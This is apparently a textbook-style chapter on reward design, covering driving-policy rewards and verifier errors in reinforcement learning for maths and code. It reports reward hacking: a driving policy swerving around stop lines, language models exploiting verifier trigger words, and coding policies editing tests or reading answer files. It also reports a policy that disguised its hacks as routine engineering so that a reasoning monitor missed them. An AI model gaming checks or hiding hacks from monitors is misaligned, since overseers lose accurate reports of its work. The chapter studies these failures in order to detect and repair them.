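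More recent work has not settled on how much a collision should count relative to reaching the goal. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward with a more complex one. Both give reaching the goal a weight of 2, but the simple reward gives a collision a weight of 0.5 and the more complex one gives it a weight of 3.

One reason for the disagreement is that people have different interests in how a car drives. Knox and colleagues list passengers, nearby pedestrians and residents, manufacturers, taxi companies and regulators, and note that the weight each group deserves may vary with the place and the vehicle. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses different reward formulas depending on whether the passenger asks for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or an emergency stop. Only the passenger can make these requests, although they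 also affect other people, such as a cyclist the car is about to overtake.

Knox and colleagues suggest putting a price on every outcome, so that designers can add the prices together without further weights. Some outcomes already have an official price, though others, such as frightening a passenger, do not. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60.

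Other designers avoid adding all the objectives together. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a system that ranks its objectives strictly and considers them in order. They recommend rulebooks, which rank some rules above others but can leave two rules unranked relative to each other. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) rewards progress and records crashes and departures from the road in a separate cost function. Instead of choosing weights, designers using these methods make other decisions, such as how to order the rules or how much cost to allow. Plain sums are also still used. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds terms for distance, speed, lane position and how the episode ends.

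Suppose two engineers follow all four steps and arrive at different formulas. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure which formula better serves the people affected. The usual practice is to train a car with each formula and watch how it drives. But bad driving could come from a bad reward function or from a learning algorithm that failed to optimise a good one.

Engineers have begun to automate parts of this process. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write candidate rewards for a racing game from a text description. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, compared the resulting drives, and people also gave feedback. The system produced cars competitive with a champion-level racing program. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses vision-language models to compute part of the reward itself.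 This saves labour, but the standard of good driving then comes from the model's judgement, which someone would have to check.

### An audit of published rewards

Knox and colleagues also developed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward without deciding what the ideal reward would be. They applied the checks to 19 papers about reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. The audit covers work published up to about 2020.

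| Check | Problem it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail offered a guarantee |
| 2. Wrong order | A worse drive earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 testable rewards scored a halfway crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving pays even when crashes are far too frequent | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
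| 4. Loopholes | The trained policy behaves badly in a way that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case; one minor case in a racing game |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The formula omits something that matters, such as comfort | No count |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms cover the same harm, such as crashes and repair costs | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the agent learns to drive acceptably | All 8 teams that described their process |
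| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor or what ends an episode | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault. The other four are warnings.

The shaping terms encouraged habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane, keeping the steering straight or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Potential-based shaping would not have changed the goal, but none of the eight shaped rewards that the researchers studied in detail even separated the shaping from the true objective. The loophole in the table came from a shaping term. A racing car that got more reward in the middle of the track always steered toward the middle, even when the fastest line was elsewhere.

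For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. The table shows the total reward for each car, and for a completed trip, under four of the nine rewards. Three of the rewards come from work with CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator.

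| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original baseline, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Following turn commands in CARLA, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout in CARLA, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Turning at a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The 2017 baseline gave 1 point per metre of progress. As the researchers read the formula, it subtracted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely and another 2 for leaving the lane on the way to the crash. Half a kilometre of progress earned 500 points, which easily outweighed both penalties.

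A completed trip earns the most under all four rewards, so a policy that could always avoid crashing would still do best. Ranking the other outcomes in the wrong order matters when the car might not arrive. In thick fog, setting off would earn more than staying put under three of these rewards, even if the car were certain to crash halfway.

### How large a crash penalty has to be

A reward function can pass the second check, by ranking a guaranteed crash below staying parked, and still favour very risky driving. The size of the crash penalty determines how much risk is acceptable, as a simple example shows.

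Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, half the trip earns 50 and staying parked earns 0. A crash subtracts C points, so a car that crashes halfway ends up with 50 − C. If C is below 50, the car that crashes scores higher than the car that stays parked.

For a larger C, suppose the car completes a fraction p of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

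p × 100 + (1 − p) × (50 − C) = 0.

Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100, which is the number of completed trips per crash. Each completed trip covers 10 km and each crashed trip 5 km, so the distance per crash is

10 × (C − 50)/100 + 5 = C/10 km.

Each kilometre earns 10 points, so C/10 kilometres of driving offset the penalty C for one crash. A penalty of 1,000 is ten times the reward for a trip, but it still makes driving worthwhile for any car that goes more than 100 km between crashes. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, C must be 10,000,000, as much as the car earns from 100,000 completed trips.

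Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the two rewards that had passed the second check. The junction reward in the table gives

p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1) = −1,

so p is about 0.83. The car should attempt the turn even if one attempt in six ends in a crash. Since the turn is only about 20 metres long, that works out at a crash every 110 metres. The other reward, for driving through crowds, was the strictest of the nine and made driving worthwhile at one crash per kilometre.

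For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would crash by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still be acceptable. The estimate is rough and counts only crashes reported to the police, but an error large enough to close that gap is hard to imagine. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and they say real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

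One objection to a realistic penalty is that it would prevent the car from learning. At the start of training, the car crashes constantly. If it crashes once per kilometre and C is 10,000,000, each kilometre earns 10 points and loses 10,000,000. Staying parked scores better than driving this badly, so the algorithm would train the car to stay parked, and it would get no practice.

Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem, which designers should solve without changing the definition of good driving. Designers could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The low penalty then acts as temporary shaping, and the car finishes training under the intended reward. This answers the objection in principle, but the researchers left it to later work to show that cars can learn this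 way.

Trial and error may explain why the penalties became so small. All eight teams that described their process chose a weighted sum and adjusted it until the algorithm learned to drive acceptably. A low crash penalty helps with that because it gets the car moving. But the resulting reward function may suit only the algorithm and the length of training that the team used.

### CaRL: one main reward and few weights

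In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a reward that worked only under particular training conditions. They started from Roach, a popular reinforcement learning planner for CARLA. Roach's reward adds up several terms that score how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and direction. Handwritten driving rules calculate these desired values.

At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to wait at green lights, because driving on risked a collision and the light would soon turn red again, when they would get the full speed reward for standing still. With more training, many of the policies stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light, in one case from 4 to 3 metres per second. The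 researchers presume that slowing down improved their chances of catching the next red light.

Each part of the speed term is sensible on its own. A car should stop at a red light, and a designer might well reward it for stopping. The mistake was to reward it for every moment spent waiting. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a related failure, in which an early version of a model for simulated drivers scored well on a speed measure even though most of the cars it steered had stalled.

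Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a formula built on route completion:

reward = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current step. The factors p₁, p₂ and so on are soft penalties between 0 and 1. For example, driving up to 8 km/h over the speed limit reduces the reward in proportion to the excess speed, and anything faster reduces it to zero. Breaking all six comfort limits halves the reward. If the car completes 0.2% of the route in a step while driving 4 km/h too fast and breaking two comfort limits, the reward is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.83, or about 0.083.

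Serious failures end the episode, so the car can earn no more reward. These failures include collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is an extra penalty, equal to 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise.

The reward function follows three principles. First, the total reward is limited to 100 per route, so waiting at a light earns nothing. Second, the reward specifies what the car should achieve, and the car has to learn how. Third, the policy with the highest possible reward also gets the highest possible benchmark score.

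The formula only partly follows the second principle, because one of the soft penalties reduces the reward as the car moves away from the middle of its lane, which is shaping by Knox and colleagues' standard. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty because without it the car learned to drive but did not keep to lanes.

They then trained policies with both rewards, using two batch sizes. The batch size is the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over for each policy update. The table shows the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

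| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With small batches, the older reward produced better drivers, presumably because its detailed hints made learning easier. With large batches, their scores collapsed. On many routes the car did not drive, since a stationary car in the right position already earned most of the position and direction rewards. CaRL suggests that small batches make updates noisier, which can help a policy escape this behavior. Larger batches also mean fewer updates from the same amount of driving, so slower learning may account for part of the collapse. But drivers trained with CaRL's reward improved under the same conditions.

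Neither reward formula changed between the two columns. A team that tuned its reward by trial and error at the smaller batch size would have kept Roach's and rejected CaRL's. How well a car drives after training also depends on how easy its reward is to learn from, so it is weak evidence about whether the reward describes good driving.

Large batches let engineers spread the work over many simulators. Jaeger and colleagues then trained for 300 million steps with a batch size of 16,384, which raised the score to 64. The best planner in their comparison, which used handwritten rules, scored 73, but it had advance information about which dangerous situations the benchmark would produce.

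### What the simpler reward leaves open

CaRL's reward still fails Knox and colleagues' second check. A car that completes half its route and then crashes earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns 0. CaRL keeps T small so that, early in training, the car does not lose points for trying to drive.

The third principle does not remove the problem, since it concerns only the best possible policy. No car drives perfectly, so the way a reward ranks imperfect drivers also matters. Suppose one car completes 90% of its trips and crashes halfway on the other 10%. It averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 49 = 94.9. A second car never crashes but always gets stuck with a tenth of the route to go, so it earns 90. The reward ranks the first car higher despite its crashes.

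The team also had to change the reward for a second simulator, nuPlan, which reconstructs recorded traffic. Each nuPlan simulation lasts exactly 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route earlier. After finishing, the car had nothing left to gain from avoiding a crash, and the policies drove aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a survival bonus worth 60 of the 100 available points. A parked car that survives now earns 60, while one that crashes halfway through the time and the route earns about 50. Before the change, the crashing car would have scored higher.

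To maximize their nuPlan score, they also trained a version whose reward copied the benchmark's own weights for progress, time to collision, speed and comfort. With twice as much training, this version scored 93.1 in traffic that responds to the car, up from 90.6. In CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse because the cars got stuck standing still. Cars in nuPlan get stuck less easily because they start at the speed of the recorded human driver. The researchers advise against this reward for general use.

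The comfort limits show that a number can be precise but have little basis. For nuPlan, the team used limits based on human driving, which allow braking at up to about 4 m/s². CARLA has no human reference values, so they allowed up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. They chose loose limits so that the car could comply, and they acknowledge that the ride might not be comfortable in a real car.

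### Red lights and stop signs in Tartu

Even a rule such as "do not run a red light", which seems to need no weighing of interests, needs a definition that a program can check. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show how much can go wrong in writing such definitions. They trained a driving policy through self-play, in which copies of the same policy control the other moving vehicles. They used a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they eventually want to use the policy in a real car.

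Their reward gives 0.25 points for each waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. It subtracts points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing the stop line at a red light. The researchers drew most of the reward's weights at random for each simulated car and gave the car its own weights as part of its input. This produced both careful and reckless drivers. For testing, they set the weights to the maximum values used in training, so running a red light subtracted 1 point, as much as four waypoints add.

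When the researchers tested the policy in CARLA, it often ran red lights. They inspected 110 of these violations by hand and found two causes.

About 84% arose because the training program and CARLA defined running a red light differently. The training program penalised a car if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA penalises a car that is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line. In these cases the car had crossed the line before the light changed, so it broke CARLA's rule while following the one it was trained on. Extra training under the old reward would not help, because that reward did not treat these cases as mistakes.

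The other 16% were reward hacking. On the training map, a stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction. The policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and enter on red without a penalty. The designers wanted cars to stay out of the junction while the light was red, but their program checked only for contact with a line. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with missing constraints and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. This case could count as either, since engineers could change the penalty or extend the line across the road.

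Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. That would close the loophole, but they would still have to decide whether to penalize a car that entered legally and is waiting to turn when the light changes.

The reward does not fully explain the result either. The researchers modelled their work on Gigaflow, a 2025 self-play system that committed very few red-light violations in CARLA. As far as they can tell, Gigaflow implemented traffic lights and the penalty in much the same way, and they do not know why its policy behaved differently.

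Stop signs raised another problem. The Tartu map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs. Yield signs are much more common there, so the researchers treated every line as a yield line and gave no penalty for crossing one. They did not want cars to stop at an empty junction. CARLA, however, expects a car to stop at every stop sign. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations:

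- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car needed to interact with.
- In 24%, the car stopped to let another vehicle go, but did so before or after the sign.
- In 14%, the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

CARLA counts all 117 violations as the same offence. The first group is acceptable driving by the standard the researchers had chosen for Tartu, but the last group, about 16 cases, would be bad driving under any standard. The total is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the policy is.

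However, the policy had not learned to yield properly. The researchers set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, which was behind a stop line. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, only one of the 63 outcomes changed. The reward measured collisions but not priority, and the cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who had priority.

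The car stopped for pedestrians waiting at a crossing in 39% of cases. If a pedestrian was already walking across, it usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove across in front of them.

Penalising a car for failing to yield at a line requires deciding whether it yielded, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for this. Checking whether the car stopped would miss drivers who see a gap early and yield by slowing slightly, while checking for collisions would miss failures to yield where the other car braked to avoid one. A program would have to work out what the car with priority would have done if undisturbed. People can often judge this by watching, and the researchers suggest combining self-play with recorded human driving to teach behaviour they cannot write a formula for.

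## Automatic verifiers for mathematics and code

Some results are easy to check automatically. For example, a few lines of code can check the answer to an arithmetic problem against an answer key. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks of this kind. The model writes an answer, and a verifier, which is a program or another model, automatically returns a reward of 1 if the answer passes or 0 if it fails.

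These rewards cost little and need no human grader for each answer. Many researchers assumed the rewards would be hard to exploit, according to Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. But someone still has to supply the answer key or tests and the code that compares results, and any of these can be wrong.

### The training loop

One training step has four parts:

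1. The training program picks a prompt, such as a mathematics problem.
2. The current policy writes a group of answers, sampling its words at random so that the answers differ.
3. The verifier gives each answer i a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group and updates the policy.

GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, makes the comparison by calculating an advantage for each answer:

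Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the words of that answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a problem, and only answer A is right. The table shows the advantages when the verifier judges correctly and when it makes mistakes.

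| Verifier's verdicts | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accepts B by mistake | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Rejects A by mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes both mistakes | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With correct verdicts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A's advantage is 0.75/0.43, or 1.73. If the verifier also accepts B, the update reinforces A and B equally. If it accepts B and rejects A, the policy learns to give answer B. If it instead rejects all four answers, they earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the problem. This also happens with a perfect verifier when a problem is so easy or so hard that every answer gets the same verdict.

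### What each kind of verifier certifies

| Verifier | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The final answer matches the key | Whether the reasoning is valid and the key is right |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | What it does on other inputs |
| Formal proof checker | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement captures the intended problem |
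| Language-model judge | The judge approved the answer | Whether the answer deserved approval |

An answer checker extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. It ignores the working, so it would accept 1/4 from a student who simplified 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, a method that fails on almost every other fraction. *Cliff* (2026) compares an answer checker with a teacher model that also reads the reasoning. The two agreed on 85% to 90% of answers, and the checker accepted a noticeable share that the teacher rejected. Some of these disagreements may be the teacher's mistakes, since a weaker teacher agreed with the checker less often. Designers have to decide whether a right answer with faulty reasoning should count as correct.

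Language-model judges can grade answers that come in too many forms for a fixed rule to check. They can also grade open-ended work against a list of criteria, although someone has to choose the criteria.

Formal proof checkers give the strongest guarantee. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the theorem is a precise formal statement, and a program called the kernel checks every step of its proof. But Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that the kernel does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. That depends on whoever translated it, and they found several ways for the translation to go wrong:

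- **Missing parts.** One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The formal version left out the second task.
- **Unexpected arithmetic.** Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The statement "a − b + b = a" looks obvious, but it is false for natural numbers when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side equals 3.
- **Contradictory assumptions.** Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a model can prove such a theorem without doing the intended mathematics. One combinatorics problem had this fault because its formal version assumed that a condition was false when it was always true.
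- **Errors in the source.** One problem had two variables the wrong way round before anyone translated it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them a program could certify the fault, for example by finding a counterexample. The versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms, so these figures are not an error rate. When such problems are used for reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for proving less than the designer wanted if a statement is too easy, and is never rewarded if the statement is false.

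The software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let one Lean command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

### Measuring verifier errors

Two numbers describe how often a verifier is wrong. The false-positive rate ρ+ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer therefore earns 1 − ρ− on average, and a wrong one earns ρ+. The difference is

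Y = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. Papers on RLVR usually write it as J, but Y avoids confusion with the expected return J(π). GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any reward common to right and wrong answers, so Y measures the remaining signal.

For example, if a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so Y = 0.7. A verifier that decides by coin toss has Y = 0. If Y is negative, wrong answers earn more on average than right ones.

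Gupta and Joshi found that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its Y was about 0.90. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

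Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. When researchers expanded the tests for the programming benchmark HumanEval 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Adding tests can also cause correct programs to be rejected. In the same study, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote wrongly rejected the reference solution.

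Language-model judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its Y was about 0.50. Some judges approve answers that contain only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, the older model Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of such answers, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%.

These tendencies all have exceptions. One answer checker accepts results that are off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or larger, and one trained judge rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. Almost all the rates were measured on fixed sets of answers, but the policy's answers change during training, so the verifier's error rates can change too.

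### Random errors mostly slow learning

An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the question or the answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect GRPO. If p is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, then in the simplest version of their model

rate of change of p = −η × (Y/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

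Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because a mix of right and wrong answers provides more to compare, and again because the same update changes a probability less when it is close to 0 or 1.

Wrong answers die out if Y is positive and take over if Y is negative. If Y is zero, the policy drifts. Suppose the policy is wrong half the time. With a perfect verifier, σ is 0.5 and p falls at a rate of 0.125η. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 10% and 20%, p falls at 0.088η, about 70% as fast. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as Y is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not its outcome. When they added random errors to the rewards for Python programming tasks, learning reversed at about Y = 0, as the formula predicts. The formula also shows that a policy with no chance of answering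 correctly cannot learn, however good the verifier is.

Lv and colleagues, one of the groups in the survey, reversed all the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so Y was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when every reward was correct. Reversing half the rewards left nothing to learn from, as the formula predicts.

However, there are three reasons not to rely on this tolerance. First, a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although Y was 0.4. Second, two verifiers with the same Y can do different amounts of harm. At Y = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were correct. Third, training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so a policy that learns slowly may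 end up worse. Many runs also penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point, which can make the shortfall permanent.

MATH-500 is a poor test of Qwen models. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training with rewards for correct answers. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, while a Llama model did so 3.8% of the time.

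### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A verifier's systematic errors depend on a feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. The policy can learn to produce that feature, so the error rate can rise during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose arithmetic because a program can mark it perfectly, so they could insert errors into the rewards and still measure true accuracy. With a perfect verifier, their two models improved from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%.

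In one set of runs, the verifier also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy fell to 0.6% with one word and levelled off at 64.3% with another, compared with 85.6% under the perfect verifier.

At the start, an answer without the word earned about 0.2 on average, because one in five was right, while an answer containing the word always earned 1. The policy therefore learned to use the word. The effect on its answers depended on the behavior that came with the word. The harmless word was a polite opening, which the policy added to mostly sound arithmetic. Once nearly every answer contained it, nearly every answer earned 1, so the reward no longer drove improvement. The harmful word was related to programming, and the policy began writing code that it could not run and inventing the output.

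Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the answers containing the trigger. When a trigger is common, a negative average leads to collapse, because the answers that contain it are worse than the rest, while a positive average leads to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tend to disappear before they do any harm.

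The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome of training. In another set of runs, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and accuracy reached a plateau. The researchers then removed half of the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted close answers on only one side of the right one. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended with lower accuracy. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

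Systematic false negatives were less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, though more slowly than usual.

Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, because the faulty verifier still rewarded it on the other steps.

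Errors like these also occur when no one introduces them deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language-model judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock phrase.

### An experiment with weak test suites

Unit tests make a different kind of systematic error. A weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, but only for one task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied how this affects training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data.

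Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, on the same 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. The only difference was the tests used to compute rewards. One version was trained with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with an extended set of about 105 per task. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps, and Zhang then scored both with extended tests on 292 tasks that they had not trained on.

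The version trained with weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On the new tasks it scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points would count as small. But training improved both versions by only about two to three points, so there was little improvement for weak tests to reduce.

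An answer that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was not necessarily wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 such answers and found that 47.57% contained wrong code, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the extended tests had rejected acceptable code, used invalid inputs, required a different convention, or hit a time or memory limit. The estimate fell from 68.84% after the first round of classification rules as Zhang examined more cases. For two other model families, the shares were 45% and 63%. Deciding which programs were correct took a lot of human judgement, even for short Python functions with more than a hundred tests each.

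A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would produce false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count correlated strongly (0.80) with the share of false rewards during training. On tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false rewards.

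### Why some false positives do little harm

Zhang found little harm from false positives and Egashira and colleagues found collapse, but the two experiments differed in whether the policy could exploit the same error across tasks. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a trigger word worked on every question, so each reward for using it reinforced a strategy that also worked on the other questions. In Zhang's, a gap in the tests for one MBPP task let certain wrong programs pass that task but didn't help on others. Even on the task with the largest persistent gap, all 55 rewarded wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit.

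Correct programs also usually passed the weak tests and earned the same reward as wrong ones that passed, so the reward did not push the policy to replace correct programs with wrong ones. The harmful trigger word, by contrast, came with a way of answering that made the arithmetic wrong.

The rewards in Zhang's experiment put some pressure on the model towards wrong code. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extended ones. Yet the share of false rewards did not grow in this experiment or in 800-step runs with the two other model families, although a modest increase could have gone undetected for one of those families. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without introducing new ones.

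These results come from small models and short tasks. A stronger model working on a whole software project has more to exploit, since it may be able to edit the tests or read the expected answers. The same trick can work on many tasks, as a trigger word does.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Reward can rise during training while accuracy falls, so a developer who watches only the reward can miss harmful errors. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of a policy's answers at first and 60% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 10% to 30%. The reward rises, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 45% to 42%.

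Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no analysis of the training record alone (the prompts, answers, verdicts and everything calculated from them) can reliably detect whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. The same verifier could be used in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it produces the same kinds of record in both worlds, and any test of the record is just as likely to flag errors in one as in the other.

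For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers, so developers need outside information about correctness. Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers and use the results to adjust each update. In their experiment with a language model, accuracy had been falling as the reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the decline.

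### Repairing faulty tasks during training

Improving tests can also supply new information about correctness. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) repaired faulty programming tasks while the policy was training on them. They used 256 software projects with several kinds of loophole, such as tests that the policy could edit and files containing the expected answers. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the 4-billion-parameter policy on 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 hacks, so it was more likely to exploit the loopholes than an ordinary model.

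Their system checks what passing programs do when they run. It looks for programs that change protected files, read data they should not need, or fail in a clean copy of the project. A suspicious program keeps its reward for that step, but a larger language model then tries to fix the task. The system adopts a fix only if it passes three checks:

1. The problem description and the existing tests must remain intact.
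2. The suspicious program must now fail.
3. A reference solution and earlier programs that raised no suspicion must still pass.

The second and third checks also protect against false alarms. If the suspicious program is valid, a fix that makes it fail should also make other valid programs fail, as long as the tests treat all valid programs alike. The system raised 448 false alarms in the two main repair runs, and the checks rejected every proposed fix.

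The table compares this method with alternatives. Hacks are programs that passed the task's tests but failed a separate, more reliable check. The last column gives the share of 120 new tasks that the policy solved without a hack at least once in eight attempts.

| Response to a suspected hack | Hacks during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove the reward, based on the model's reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
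| Remove the reward, based on running the program | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Leave the program out of the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair tasks before training only | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair tasks during training | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Penalties based on reading the model's reasoning failed because the policy learned to describe its hacks as routine engineering. After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of them. Penalties based on running the program stopped the hacks but also took rewards away from slow but valid programs. Removing tasks left only 5 of 256 by step 55, partly because false alarms accumulated. Hacks appeared earliest on hard tasks, where honest solutions were rare.

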